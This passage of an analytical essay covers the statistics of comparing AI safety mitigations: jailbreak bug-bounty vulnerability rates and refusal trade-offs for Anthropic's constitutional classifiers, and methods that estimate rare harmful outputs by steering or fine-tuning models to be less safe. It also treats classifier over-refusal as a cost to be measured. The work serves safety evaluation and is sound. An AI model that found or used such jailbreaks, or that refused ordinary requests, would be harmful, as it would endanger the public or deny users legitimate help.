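| Final version | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

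The first generation checks requests and answers separately, while the exchange classifier checks them together. The cascade reduces computation by screening every exchange with a small classifier and sending only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity does the screening with almost no extra computation.

The final version does better than the first generation on all three measures, but the evidence that it fails less often is weak. If the two were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a split of the 14 vulnerabilities at least this favorable to the final version about 15% of the time. Detecting a difference between 18.7 and 5.1 vulnerabilities per million queries with 80% power would take about a million queries per system. The 198,000 queries took an estimated 1,736 hours, so a million would take nearly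 8,800 hours.

Even that assumes the queries are independent, but Kaur would count each tester's whole campaign as one trial. The guarded model also changed between systems, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward before testing the last two systems.

The size of the fall in refusals depends on which system is the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from 5,000 conversations and a filter that covered only chemical weapons. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, refusals fell by 32%, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. All these rates may include some requests that the filters were right to refuse.

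### A rise that was "not significant"

Anthropic says in its announcement of the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That rise is 19 extra refusals. Whether it is significant depends on how often the model refused without the classifiers, but the paper's text gives only the increase. The table treats the guarded and unguarded systems as independent samples of 5,000 conversations each.

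| Assumed refusal rate without classifiers | Observed rise, in standard errors | 95% interval for the rise, in points | Rise detectable with 80% power, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 0.06 to 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 1.8 | −0.04 to 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2% | 1.3 | −0.19 to 0.95 | 0.86 |

On this reading, Anthropic's statement is correct if the starting rate was above about 0.8%. But with a starting rate of 1%, the sample had only a 42% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.38 percentage points. An 80% chance would have required about 12,800 conversations per arm.

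A paired analysis could reverse this conclusion. In a separate test on chemistry conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the classifiers on answers the model had already given, so the classifiers could add refusals but not remove any. If they did the same with the 5,000 conversations, 19 changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of about 0.000004, and the 95% Wilson interval for the rise is 0.24 to 0.59 percentage points. That design could have detected a rise as small as 0.16 percentage points with 80% power.

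Under either analysis, the best estimate is 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. As with lopinavir–ritonavir, missing a significance threshold doesn't show that the effect is zero. Anthropic later listed the 0.38% increase among the first system's trade-offs.

### One loss for both mistakes

To choose between filters, the developer can combine the two error rates into one loss per request:

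loss = w × f + r

Here f is the share of attack prompts that succeed, r is the share of harmless requests refused, and w is the weight on failures. Like the lymphedema weight in MSLT-II, w puts different harms on one scale. If a is the share of real requests that are attacks, and one successful attack is as bad as v harmless refusals, then w = a × v. Harmless requests make up nearly all traffic, so r needs no similar correction. With one attack in 10,000 requests and v = 1,000, w is 0.1. If some failures are worse than others, the developer can weight them by severity when calculating f.

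In Anthropic's test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, the first classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This reduction of 81.6 points outweighs the 0.38-point rise in refusals if w is above 0.0038/0.816, or about 0.0047. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the classifiers are worth having when a successful attack is worse than about 47 refusals. Including the computing cost would raise this threshold, but the developer can get that cost from its bills without sampling.

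In general, if A lets fewer attacks through than B but refuses more harmless requests, A has the lower loss when

w > (r_A − r_B) / (f_B − f_A)

If one filter is better on both counts, w doesn't matter. By the point estimates, the final version is better than the first generation on both. The cascade refuses less often than the final version, so the final version is preferable only if w is above 0.00014/0.0000037, or about 38. With one attack in 10,000 requests, a vulnerability would have to be as bad as about 375,000 refusals to justify choosing the final version over the cascade. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a vulnerability is a method that an attacker can reuse rather than one harmful answer.

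But the threshold of 38 is almost worthless as an estimate. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the six vulnerabilities would favor the final version at least as much as they did about half the time. The cascade may even be more robust, in which case the cascade is better at every w. Comparing refusal rates would also take fewer queries than comparing failure rates, which would take nearly 8 million per system.

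### Splitting the budget between two prompt sets

A developer can't measure both error rates on the same prompts, because f requires attacks and r requires harmless requests. With n_f attack prompts and n_r harmless ones per arm, the standard error of the difference in loss is

s = √(w² × V_f/n_f + V_r/n_r)

where V_f and V_r are the variances of a single outcome, summed over the two filters. Maximum regret is again about 0.170s. If w is large, the first term dominates, and extra harmless prompts hardly reduce the noise. If w is small, the same is true of extra attacks.

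For a fixed total, s is smallest when the developer divides the prompts in proportion to the noise from each term:

n_f / n_r = w × √V_f / √V_r

Suppose a developer can do 5,000 runs per arm and believes neither filter lets through more than 5% of attacks or refuses more than 0.5% of harmless requests. Then V_f is at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 and V_r is at most 0.00995. The table gives the best split for several weights, with regret measured in refusals, or their equivalent in failures, per 10,000 requests.

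| Weight w | Attack prompts | Harmless prompts | Maximum regret, best split | Maximum regret, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,180 | 3,820 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 2,405 | 2,595 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3,777 | 1,223 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 4,843 | 157 | 76 | 105 |

An even split does almost as well unless one term is much noisier. At worst it raises maximum regret by 41%, so a developer unsure of w can use it without much harm. The last row is only a rough guide, because 157 harmless prompts would produce fewer than one refusal on average.

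Suppose A actually lets through 4% of attacks and refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, while B lets through 5% and refuses 0.2%. A is better when w is above 0.003/0.01 = 0.3, and B is better when it is below. With w = 1, A's loss is 0.045 and B's is 0.052. With w = 0.1, A's is 0.009 and B's is 0.007. With the splits in the table, the developer picks the worse filter about 9% of the time when w is 1 and 11% when it is 0.1.

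If the developer instead uses all 5,000 runs on attacks and adopts the filter that lets fewer through, they choose A 99% of the time. A is the wrong choice when w = 0.1, and regret is about 20 per 10,000 requests, compared with 2 under the best split. Adding more attack prompts would make the developer even more likely to choose A.

The developer can also start from a tolerable shortfall and calculate the total number of runs per arm:

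N = (w√V_f + √V_r)² × (0.170/ε)²

For an ε of 5 refusals per 10,000 requests, this gives about 2,000 runs when w is 0.1, 19,000 when it is 1, and 1.2 million when it is 10. Once the failure term dominates, doubling w nearly quadruples the sample. But ε is measured in refusals, so a developer who considers each failure twice as bad may also accept a larger ε to avoid the same number of failures.

Attack prompts usually cost more than harmless ones, especially if people write them. The best ratio of attacks to harmless prompts is inversely proportional to the square root of their relative cost, so if an attack run costs four times as much as a harmless one, the best ratio is half what it would be if they cost the same.

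Developers can sometimes get harmless prompts from real traffic at almost no cost. Cunningham and colleagues measured the final version's refusals through a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter processes real traffic without affecting the answers. A developer who can do this for both filters has so many harmless requests that the second noise term nearly disappears. The paid budget can then go entirely to attacks, as long as the loss still includes the refusal rates.

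### Who sets the weight

The developer is best placed to estimate one part of w, the share of requests that are attacks (a), because it sees the traffic. The other part, v, is a value judgment, and the developer has a commercial interest in keeping it low, because refusals annoy paying customers while the harm from a successful attack falls mostly on other people. A regulator or another outside body should therefore have a say in v for failures that endanger the public.

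Refusals are also unevenly distributed. In Sharma and colleagues' test on 1,000 chemistry-related conversations, the model alone refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused in ordinary traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A filter may seriously obstruct chemists while barely affecting the average user, so whoever sets v should consider the groups refused most often as well as the average.

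The parties may not need to agree on an exact weight. If the preferred filter changes at w = 0.3 and everyone's estimate of w is above 1, they will all choose A. An evaluator can publish f and r separately, along with the value of w at which the choice changes. A developer should still commit to a weight, or at least a range, before seeing the results, because it could otherwise pick whichever w favors the cheaper filter.

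### A limit on failures instead of a trade-off

With any finite w, a large enough reduction in refusals can justify more failures. That is reasonable if a failure is an offensive joke. If a failure could help someone kill thousands of people, many would object that sparing millions of users a small annoyance cannot justify it, especially since the victims would not have benefited. Estimates of v for such a failure could also differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so the result would depend mostly on who chose the number.

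Alternatively, the developer can set a hard limit on the failure rate and reject any filter that exceeds it, however few requests the filter refuses. The developer then compares only the remaining filters by their loss. Anthropic described its policy in similar terms in 2025, saying it could deploy models with dangerous capabilities as long as safeguards reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

When tuning the first classifiers, though, Sharma and colleagues limited refusals, choosing the settings that blocked the most attacks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. They set looser limits on two other sets of prompts. This approach keeps the product usable but does not limit failures. It also implies a value for the weight w. If a slightly stricter setting would block another 2% of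 attacks and refuse another 0.1% of harmless requests, a developer who declines it is acting as if w were below 0.05.

Under a limit on failures, a filter just above the limit is unacceptable and one just below it is fine, even if the first refuses far fewer requests. A limit of zero would again lead to a filter that refuses everything. Someone also still has to choose the limit, which involves much of the same judgment as choosing v.

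Verifying a limit can also take many queries. Suppose a regulator requires 95% confidence that a system has fewer than 20 high-risk vulnerabilities per million red-team queries. If the queries are independent, the upper bound is 18.5 for the cascade and 24.0 for the final version. The cascade would pass and the final version would fail, despite its lower observed rate, because testers made nearly three times as many queries against the cascade. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, meaning ones that work across most questions in a domain. A regulator would have to decide whether to count such discoveries, a decision that can't be calculated from the bounty's 569,000 queries.

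For catastrophic failures, a limit is still the better starting point, because the trade-off depends heavily on v, which is almost arbitrary. The developer then needs enough attack runs to check the limit. By the rule of three, checking a limit of 10 per million takes about 300,000 independent queries without a vulnerability.

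## Estimating failure rates too small to count

Counting becomes impractical when failures are rare enough. Checking that there is no more than one vulnerability per million queries would take about 3 million queries. Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate failure rates without waiting for failures to occur. Angell and colleagues (April 2026) sample answers from deliberately less safe versions of a model that often give harmful answers, then calculate how often the original model would give the same answers.

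Methods like this could make it possible to compare two mitigations, A and B, with far fewer samples. But they can miss some kinds of failure, and if they miss more of A's failures than B's, A can look safer than B even when it isn't.

### How reweighting works

For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the less safe version gives it. The developer samples k answers from the less safe version, and a judge marks each one as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0). The importance-sampling estimate of the original model's failure rate is

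estimate = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k answers

If the less safe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The developer can calculate both probabilities, p(x) and q(x), exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. The estimate is correct on average if the less safe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

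How much the estimate varies depends on how well the two models match. If P is the true failure rate, the variance is

(1/k) × [sum of p(x)²/q(x) over all harmful answers − P²]

compared with P(1 − P)/k for direct sampling. The ratio of the direct variance to this one, R, is the factor by which reweighting cuts the required sample.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer in 0.01% of runs and the less safe version does so in 20%, with each harmful answer 2,000 times as likely under the less safe version. In 1,000 samples from the less safe version, the developer can expect about 200 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000. This gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original model, with a relative error of about 6%. R is 2,500. In 1,000 runs of the original model, the developer would probably have seen no failures at all.

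Suppose the failures are of two kinds. The original model produces the first kind in 0.008% of runs and the second in 0.002%. The less safe version produces the first kind in 20% of runs but the second in only 0.001%, half as often as the original. In 99% of evaluations with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about 0.008%, a fifth too low. In the other 1%, it appears with a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.21%. The estimate is still correct on average, but R has dropped from 2,500 to 2.5. The developer usually can't detect the problem, because the estimated relative error is again 6% when a batch contains only the first kind of failure.

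### The savings and the check against brute force

Angell and colleagues make a model less safe with activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it writes. They find the direction in which these activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, then partly remove it so that the model refuses less often. They can keep the steered model close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the test requests to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

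The paper tests the method on five open models with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. For each request, it compares an estimate from 1,000 samples of the steered model with one from 10,000 direct runs. The two estimates agreed for most requests, and the paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. For example, it reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of about 0.01%.

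A second test used harmless but leading questions to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. Reweighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

The brute-force check is weak for the rarest failures. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 runs produce about ten failures, which gives a 95% interval of 0.048% to 0.18%. A single failure gives an interval of 0.0003% to 0.056%, and an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and still fall inside it. The comparison also leaves out requests on which the direct runs produced no failures. One of the published estimates is 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 runs can't confirm.

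The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts can't use it. It also relies on an automated judge, which may miss harmful answers no matter how often they occur.

### Other ways to reach rare failures

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also reweight samples from an altered model, but they alter the model by training it further. The training uses a substitute score that rises as the model gets closer to the failure, so they don't need examples of the failure to start with. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the appearance of particular tokens with a probability below one in 10 million, the method reduced computation by an average factor of more than 800, including the computation used for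 training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is useful for distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion, but much too coarse for determining whether A halves B's failure rate.

Weighted ensemble sampling leaves the model unchanged. It starts many answers in parallel, pauses them at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. If an answer with a weight of 1/1,000 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 1/10,000.

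*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is correct on average however one groups the answers, but the savings depend on good grouping. For toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best reported version had an R of 2.2, while grouping by a toxicity score alone had an R of 0.38, worse than direct sampling. The spread reported for the paper's implementation of Angell and colleagues' method implies an R of about 0.6. This test used one prompt on a very small model and was run by the developers of a rival method, but it shows that a saving of 10 to 20 times isn't guaranteed.

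ALE, short for Amplify, Locate, Estimate, is designed for models that developers have fine-tuned to fail less often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities and exaggerate the reversal until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back, assuming that its logarithm follows a straight line:

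rate in the fine-tuned model = measured rate × e^(−slope × distance)

The token probabilities of the sampled failures give the slope, so one batch of samples is enough. In the paper's introductory example, 124 of 1,024 samples failed at a distance of 5.5 from the fine-tuned model. With a slope of 1.6, chosen here for illustration, the fine-tuned model's estimated failure rate would be about 0.002%. A slope 10% lower would raise that estimate by a factor of 2.4.

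Tests of ALE used short programming tasks and Qwen3-8B, an open model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next token. They search the model's internal activations instead of its inputs, moving toward the rare outcome through a series of less rare ones. They also propose a loss for scoring such estimates that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. In one special case, if r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

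r − ln r − 1

The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. An estimate of zero would make the loss infinite, so the general version adds a small constant to keep it finite. The new method often beat the best existing one when the two errors were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could win because it tended to overestimate.

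A developer checking whether a mitigation is safe enough may well prefer overestimates of its failure rate. When the developer is choosing between A and B, overestimating both rates by the same factor does not change their ranking, but overestimating only one can. The developer should therefore judge an estimator for this choice by the regret of the decisions it leads to.

### Fewer runs for the same comparison

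The sample sizes for power and for regret are both proportional to the variance V, so a method that divides V by R in both arms also divides both sample sizes by R. With failure rates capped at 1 in 10,000 and R = 10, detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about 47,000 runs per arm instead of 471,000, and keeping regret within a tenth of the cap takes about 4,600 instead of 46,000.

These figures assume that R applies at the rates where regret is largest and that no single sample dominates the estimate. The developer also has to include the cost of generating unlabeled samples. On the short programming tasks, ALE used about 14,300 labeled samples and nearly 36,000 unlabeled ones. That is worthwhile if people label the answers, but less so if generating them is the main expense.

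### When the method misses more in one arm

The earlier model with two kinds of failure, here called A, has a true failure rate of 0.01%, but its estimated rate is usually about 0.008%. Suppose a second model, B, fails in 0.009% of runs, always in the first way, and its less safe version produces these failures 20% of the time. With 1,000 samples per arm, the developer wrongly prefers A in about 90% of evaluations. With 10,000 samples per arm, the figure is still about 90%, because the extra samples reduce the noise but still rarely include A's second kind of failure.

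Hundreds of thousands of samples would correct the ranking in this example, but no number of samples will if the less safe version of A never produces the second kind of failure or the judge doesn't recognize it. If the biases in the two arms can differ by b, the evaluation can reverse any true gap smaller than b, so maximum regret can't fall below b. If failure rates are capped at 0.01% and ε is 0.001%, missing 10% of the failures in one arm can use up the whole tolerance.

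Reichherzer and colleagues provide an example of unequal bias. They fine-tuned a model to load files safely when writing a function that converts a data file from one format to another, then compared two successive versions from this training. Direct counts found 5 failures in 50,000 runs for the earlier version (0.01%) and 8 in 100,000 for the later one (0.008%), so the two were about equally good. Reweighting the amplified samples gave rates of about 0.11% and 0.0003%, which made the later version's failure rate look more than 300 times lower. Extrapolation still made it look nine times lower.

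The remaining failures differed from the kind the training targeted. In every failure counted directly, the code loaded the file safely but did not handle an error caused by a malicious file. Reversing the training seldom produced such failures because it mainly brought back the unsafe loading that the training had removed. The same could happen with any mitigation that removes a common failure and leaves a rarer one.

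The table shows how errors of the size found in this study would affect the choice between two mitigations. It assumes errors are independent in the two arms and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. "Pilot-based reweighting" uses a labeled pilot and Angell and colleagues' criterion to choose where to sample, but with ALE's amplified models.

| Method and task | Typical spread of errors | Chance of picking a mitigation that fails twice as often | Maximum regret, as a share of the rate cap |
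|---|---|---|---|
| Short expressions, ALE extrapolation | Factor of 1.78 | 20% | 11% |
| Short expressions, pilot-based reweighting | Factor of 1.32 | 4% | 6% |
| Whole functions, ALE extrapolation | Factor of 2.36 | 28% | 14% |
| Whole functions, pilot-based reweighting | Factor of 4.10 | 36% | 19% |

These results are impressive for short expressions, which tend to fail in only one way. ALE used 1,024 labeled samples per batch, and its maximum regret is close to that of direct sampling with 46,000 runs per arm at a cap of 0.01%. With 1,024 direct runs per arm and failure rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, a developer would pick the worse mitigation 48% of the time. The errors in the table include noise in the direct counts, so the methods may be somewhat better than they look.

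The methods are less reliable for whole functions, which can fail in several ways. More direct runs steadily reduce regret, but more amplified samples won't remove an error caused by failures that the amplified model hardly ever writes.

### Checks for missed failures

The best evidence comes from failures that the original models produced themselves, in direct runs, red-teaming or real use. For each one, the developer can calculate the weight p(x)/q(x) without generating anything new. A weight above 1 means that the less safe version gives that answer less often than the original does, so the estimate probably misses similar failures. The developer should check both arms, since a method can work well for A and badly for B.

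Validating a method only where failures are common can lead a developer to trust it too much where they are rare. Reichherzer and colleagues measured coverage, the share of directly observed failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified ones. For the less-trained versions of the model, which failed in 0.4% to 2.9% of runs, coverage was at least 82%. Of the six further-trained versions, which failed much less often, four had coverage of 61% or less, including two with zero.

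If the developer has observed no failures directly, they can compare estimates that depend on different assumptions. On one task, extrapolation came within a third of the direct count, while reweighting the same samples gave about a hundredth of it. A disagreement that large is a clear sign that at least one estimate is wrong. But a smaller disagreement doesn't rule out large errors. For the later version in the file-loading task, the two estimates differed by only a factor of three, yet both were much too low, by factors of about 8 and 24.

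The developer can also expose problems by changing how they make the model unsafe. Reichherzer and colleagues moved their sampling point to test the reweighting. At a moderate shift, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three. One step further, an answer that had provided 99% of one estimate no longer appeared, so that estimate was too low by a factor of 283. When comparing two mitigations, the developer can also look for kinds of failure that appear in only one arm's samples, then test whether the other model can produce them.

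Standard errors are a poor check on a reweighted estimate because they reflect only the failures in the sample. In the file-loading task, the 95% interval for the later version's reweighted estimate ran from 2% to 9% of the direct count.

Broadening the definition of failure after sampling can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues sampled stories above a high toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the samples. Their implementation of Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the failure rate at the lower threshold by 58%. The weighted ensemble versions were off by only 1% to 14% because they had sampled from the original model throughout.

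### From one prompt to all use

Most of these methods estimate how often a model fails on a single prompt. The failure rate over all use is the average of these per-prompt rates, weighted by how often users send each prompt. The number of prompts that can cause a failure is different from both rates, because it doesn't depend on how often users send those prompts or how often the model fails on them.

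*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 150 barely changed the share of answers that were unsafe, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but doubled the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer, from 771 to 1,554.

The two measures can rank mitigations differently. Suppose A fails on average once in 10,000 runs on each of 1,000 equally common prompts, while B fails in 20% of runs on one prompt and never on the others. After 10,000 runs per prompt, about 630 prompts will have failed at least once under A and only one under B, even though B has twice as many failures overall.

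Rates can also differ greatly between similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite requests in 25 ways without trying to break the safeguards, and the estimated rate for one request to Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for the original wording would have been almost useless for judging how the model handles that request.

This variation limits how much reweighting can save when the developer wants the rate over all use. Reweighting, like sampling more responses per prompt, doesn't remove the noise from the choice of prompts, so R can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is again the correlation between runs on the same prompt. If 1% of prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, ρ is about 0.1 and R is at most about 10. If those prompts fail half the time, R is at most about 2, and the developer needs more prompts rather than better estimates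 for each one.

Outside evaluators who can't see a model's probabilities can compare models on a fixed, artificial set of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts at random from another model's vocabulary and search for those that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. They estimate each rate by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, so three steps of 10% each give 0.1%. The rates are comparable across models but vary substantially with the model used to generate the prompts. The researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

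Jones and colleagues try to predict failures when a model receives far more prompts than the developer tested. They extrapolate from the ten prompts with the highest failure probabilities in an evaluation to the most dangerous prompt in a larger set. Their method assumes that −ln(failure probability) for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the most dangerous prompt in 100 fails once in a million runs and the most dangerous in 1,000 fails once in 10,000, this value has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 should then fail about once in 460 runs, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 60.

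In tests that used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because measuring the probability of any harmful answer took too many runs. Angell and colleagues suggest that their method could estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead. The forecasts require later prompts to resemble the tested ones.

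A developer can use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten to learn that a dangerous prompt is likely to turn up, but not to tell which of two similar mitigations is better. The probability of at least one failure can't show this either once the number of uses is large enough. If mitigation A fails once in a million uses and mitigation B fails twice, both are practically certain to fail at least once in 10 million uses. The expected numbers of failures, 10 and 20, still show the difference.

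## Product experiments: letting costs and stakes set the sample

Companies often test two versions of a web page or an email on part of their audience, then give everyone else the version that did better. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, calculate how large such a test should be to maximize total profit. For a website that expects 100,000 visitors, they recommend showing each version to 2,284 people, whereas a power calculation requires 18,468.

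The method calculates the sample size from the size of the audience and the likely gap between the versions, without a target difference or a tolerable shortfall. A developer can size a safety evaluation similarly, using the cost of a run and the cost of a failure.

### Testing on part of the audience

A larger test makes the final choice more reliable, but half of the people in the test get the worse version. Feit and Berman balance the two using a prior, which assumes that each version's true average comes from the same bell curve. Let N be the whole audience, and let ω be the variance of one person's response divided by the variance of that bell curve. The most profitable test gives each version to

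n = √(Nω/4 + (3ω/4)²) − 3ω/4

people. For the website, Feit and Berman took the prior from 2,101 earlier tests, in which click rates averaged 68% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between versions. This makes ω about 242.

| Test | Visitors per version | Chance of choosing the worse page | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, choice by coin toss | 0 | 50% | 68,000 |
| Most profitable | 2,284 | 10.0% | 69,536 |
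| Power calculation | 18,468 | 3.6% | 69,060 |

The larger test chooses the worse page less often but costs 476 clicks, because it leaves far fewer visitors to benefit from the choice. (The last row assumes that the company adopts the winner even without statistical significance.)

The power formula ignores the size of the audience, so it can require more people than the audience contains. In an advertising example with an audience of one million, it requires 4.8 million people per group, compared with 11,391 for the profit formula. The sample size it requires also grows with the variance of the responses, while the profit formula's sample size grows at most with their standard deviation.

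Developers can't simply apply the profit formula to rare failures. Feit and Berman warn that its normal approximation gives too small a sample for rates below 5% or above 95%, and they recommend an exact calculation instead.

### The same problem without a prior

A planner who distrusts priors might choose the test size that minimizes maximum regret over the whole audience. With n people per arm, regret is

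n × gap + (N − 2n) × gap × (probability of choosing the worse option)

Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Prior-Free Sample Size Design for Test-and-Roll Experiments*, find that this criterion leads to implausibly small tests. For 10,000 people and yes-or-no outcomes, it gives a test with just 115 people in each arm. In a larger test, the worst case is an option that always works against one that never does. A few observations would show which is better, but everyone in the arm with the worse option still suffers the full loss.

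The sample size in the worked design depends heavily on the assumed limit on the gap. With a limit of 10 points, the same calculation gives about 580 people per arm. If outcomes follow a bell curve and the averages can take any value, maximum regret is infinite for every sample size, so the criterion can't be used to choose one.

Kawato and Sakaguchi propose considering one more pair of people at a time. Each added pair puts one extra person on the worse option. The planner keeps adding pairs as long as, for some true rates, another pair would spare more than one later person from the worse option. For bell-curve outcomes, this rule puts a third of the population in the test, or N/6 per arm. The fraction is about the same for yes-or-no outcomes in large populations, provided neither option's rate is close to 0 or 100%.

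This exclusion matters for safety mitigations. If one option never fails and the other very rarely does, the rule can put nearly half the population in the test. Kawato and Sakaguchi call such cases pathological, but a developer comparing two good mitigations may well face such a case.

The rule also protects only against stopping too early. In Feit and Berman's website example, it would require testing 16,667 visitors per version, nearly as many as the power calculation requires. Under their prior, a test that large would yield about 415 fewer clicks than the most profitable test.

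### When runs cost money and test failures harm nobody

An offline evaluation uses test tasks instead of real users, so its failures harm nobody and it doesn't reduce the number of later uses. The developer limits the sample only because runs cost money.

Let c be the cost of a run, U the number of later uses and L the loss from one failure. Using the earlier approximation for maximum regret, 0.170 × √(V/n), the total cost in the worst case is

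2nc + U × L × 0.170 × √(V/n)

The first term rises with n and the second falls. The total is lowest when one more run in each arm costs as much as it saves:

2c = ½ × 0.170 × U × L × √V / n^(3/2)

Solving for n gives

n = (0.0425 × U × L × √V / c)^(2/3)

The sample therefore grows as the two-thirds power of the stakes, U × L. If the stakes are eight times as high, the developer should make four times as many runs.

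Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments*, derive the same exponent for dividing a fixed number of participants among groups that can each receive a different treatment. They also find that if everyone must receive the same treatment, each group's share of the sample should match its share of the population. A developer who will adopt one mitigation for all users should therefore sample types of use in proportion to how common they are.

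Suppose a run costs $0.50, the system will be used 100 million times, each failure costs $10, and neither mitigation fails in more than 0.1% of runs. Then V is at most 0.002, and n is about 24,000 runs per arm. The runs for both arms cost $24,000, and the maximum expected loss from a wrong choice is $49,000, or 4,900 extra failures.

| Change to the example | Runs per arm | Cost of runs | Maximum expected loss from the choice |
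|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24,000 | $24,000 | $49,000 |
| 1 billion uses, or $100 per failure | 113,000 | $113,000 | $226,000 |
| 10 million uses, or $1 per failure | 5,200 | $5,200 | $10,500 |
| $5 per run | 5,200 | $52,000 | $105,000 |
| Rate cap of 1% | 52,000 | $52,000 | $105,000 |
| No rate cap | 153,000 | $153,000 | $307,000 |

With the worked design's correction for unequal rates, 24,000 falls to about 23,000 and the 5,200 in the third row to about 4,500.

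At the best sample size, the maximum expected loss is always twice the cost of the runs. If a developer's plan has a maximum expected loss much more than twice the cost of its runs, more runs are worth buying.

The exact sample size isn't critical. Doubling the best sample raises the total cost by 14%, and halving it raises it by 11%. A power calculation for detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% gives 47,050 runs per arm. With that sample, the total cost would be about $82,000 instead of $73,000, as long as the developer still adopted whichever mitigation failed less often.

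### Which failures have a price

In the example, a price of $10 per failure replaces the choice of ε, but choosing ε also implicitly sets a price. With a cap of 0.1% and an ε of a tenth of the cap, the worked design required 4,600 runs per arm. That is about the best sample size for 100 million uses if each run costs $0.50 and each failure costs $1. If the developer thinks a failure costs more than $1, its ε is too large.

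Some failures are easy to price. If a coding agent deletes a file, the developer can estimate the time it takes to restore it. A customer-service model's mistakes lead to refunds and complaints that the company already records. The price should include losses to other people. If each failure costs the developer $1 and its users $9, a developer who counts only its own loss will plan 5,200 runs per arm instead of 24,000.

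Health services even put a price on illness and death. *Value-based clinical trials*, by Alban, Chick and Forster, notes that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence may value a year of life in full health at £20,000, and uses such a value to compare a medical trial's benefits with its cost. People can dispute the price, but it is public and applies to many decisions, so a planner can't adjust it to suit one trial.

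A rough price is often good enough. In the example, the developer's total cost is 51% above the minimum if the price used is ten times too low, and 86% above it if the price is ten times too high.

The method is much less useful when estimates of L differ by a factor of a million, as they might for help with a biological weapon, because the recommended sample sizes then differ by a factor of 10,000. The calculation also treats one chance in a thousand of losing a billion dollars as equal to a certain loss of a million. Feit and Berman recommend other approaches for decision makers who are averse to risk or for whom a worse option would be very costly. For catastrophic failures, a limit on the failure rate, as discussed for the classifiers, is a better starting point.

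### What information is worth under a prior

The $49,000 loss in the example occurs only at the worst pair of failure rates. A developer with a prior can instead average the loss over all the pairs it considers possible.

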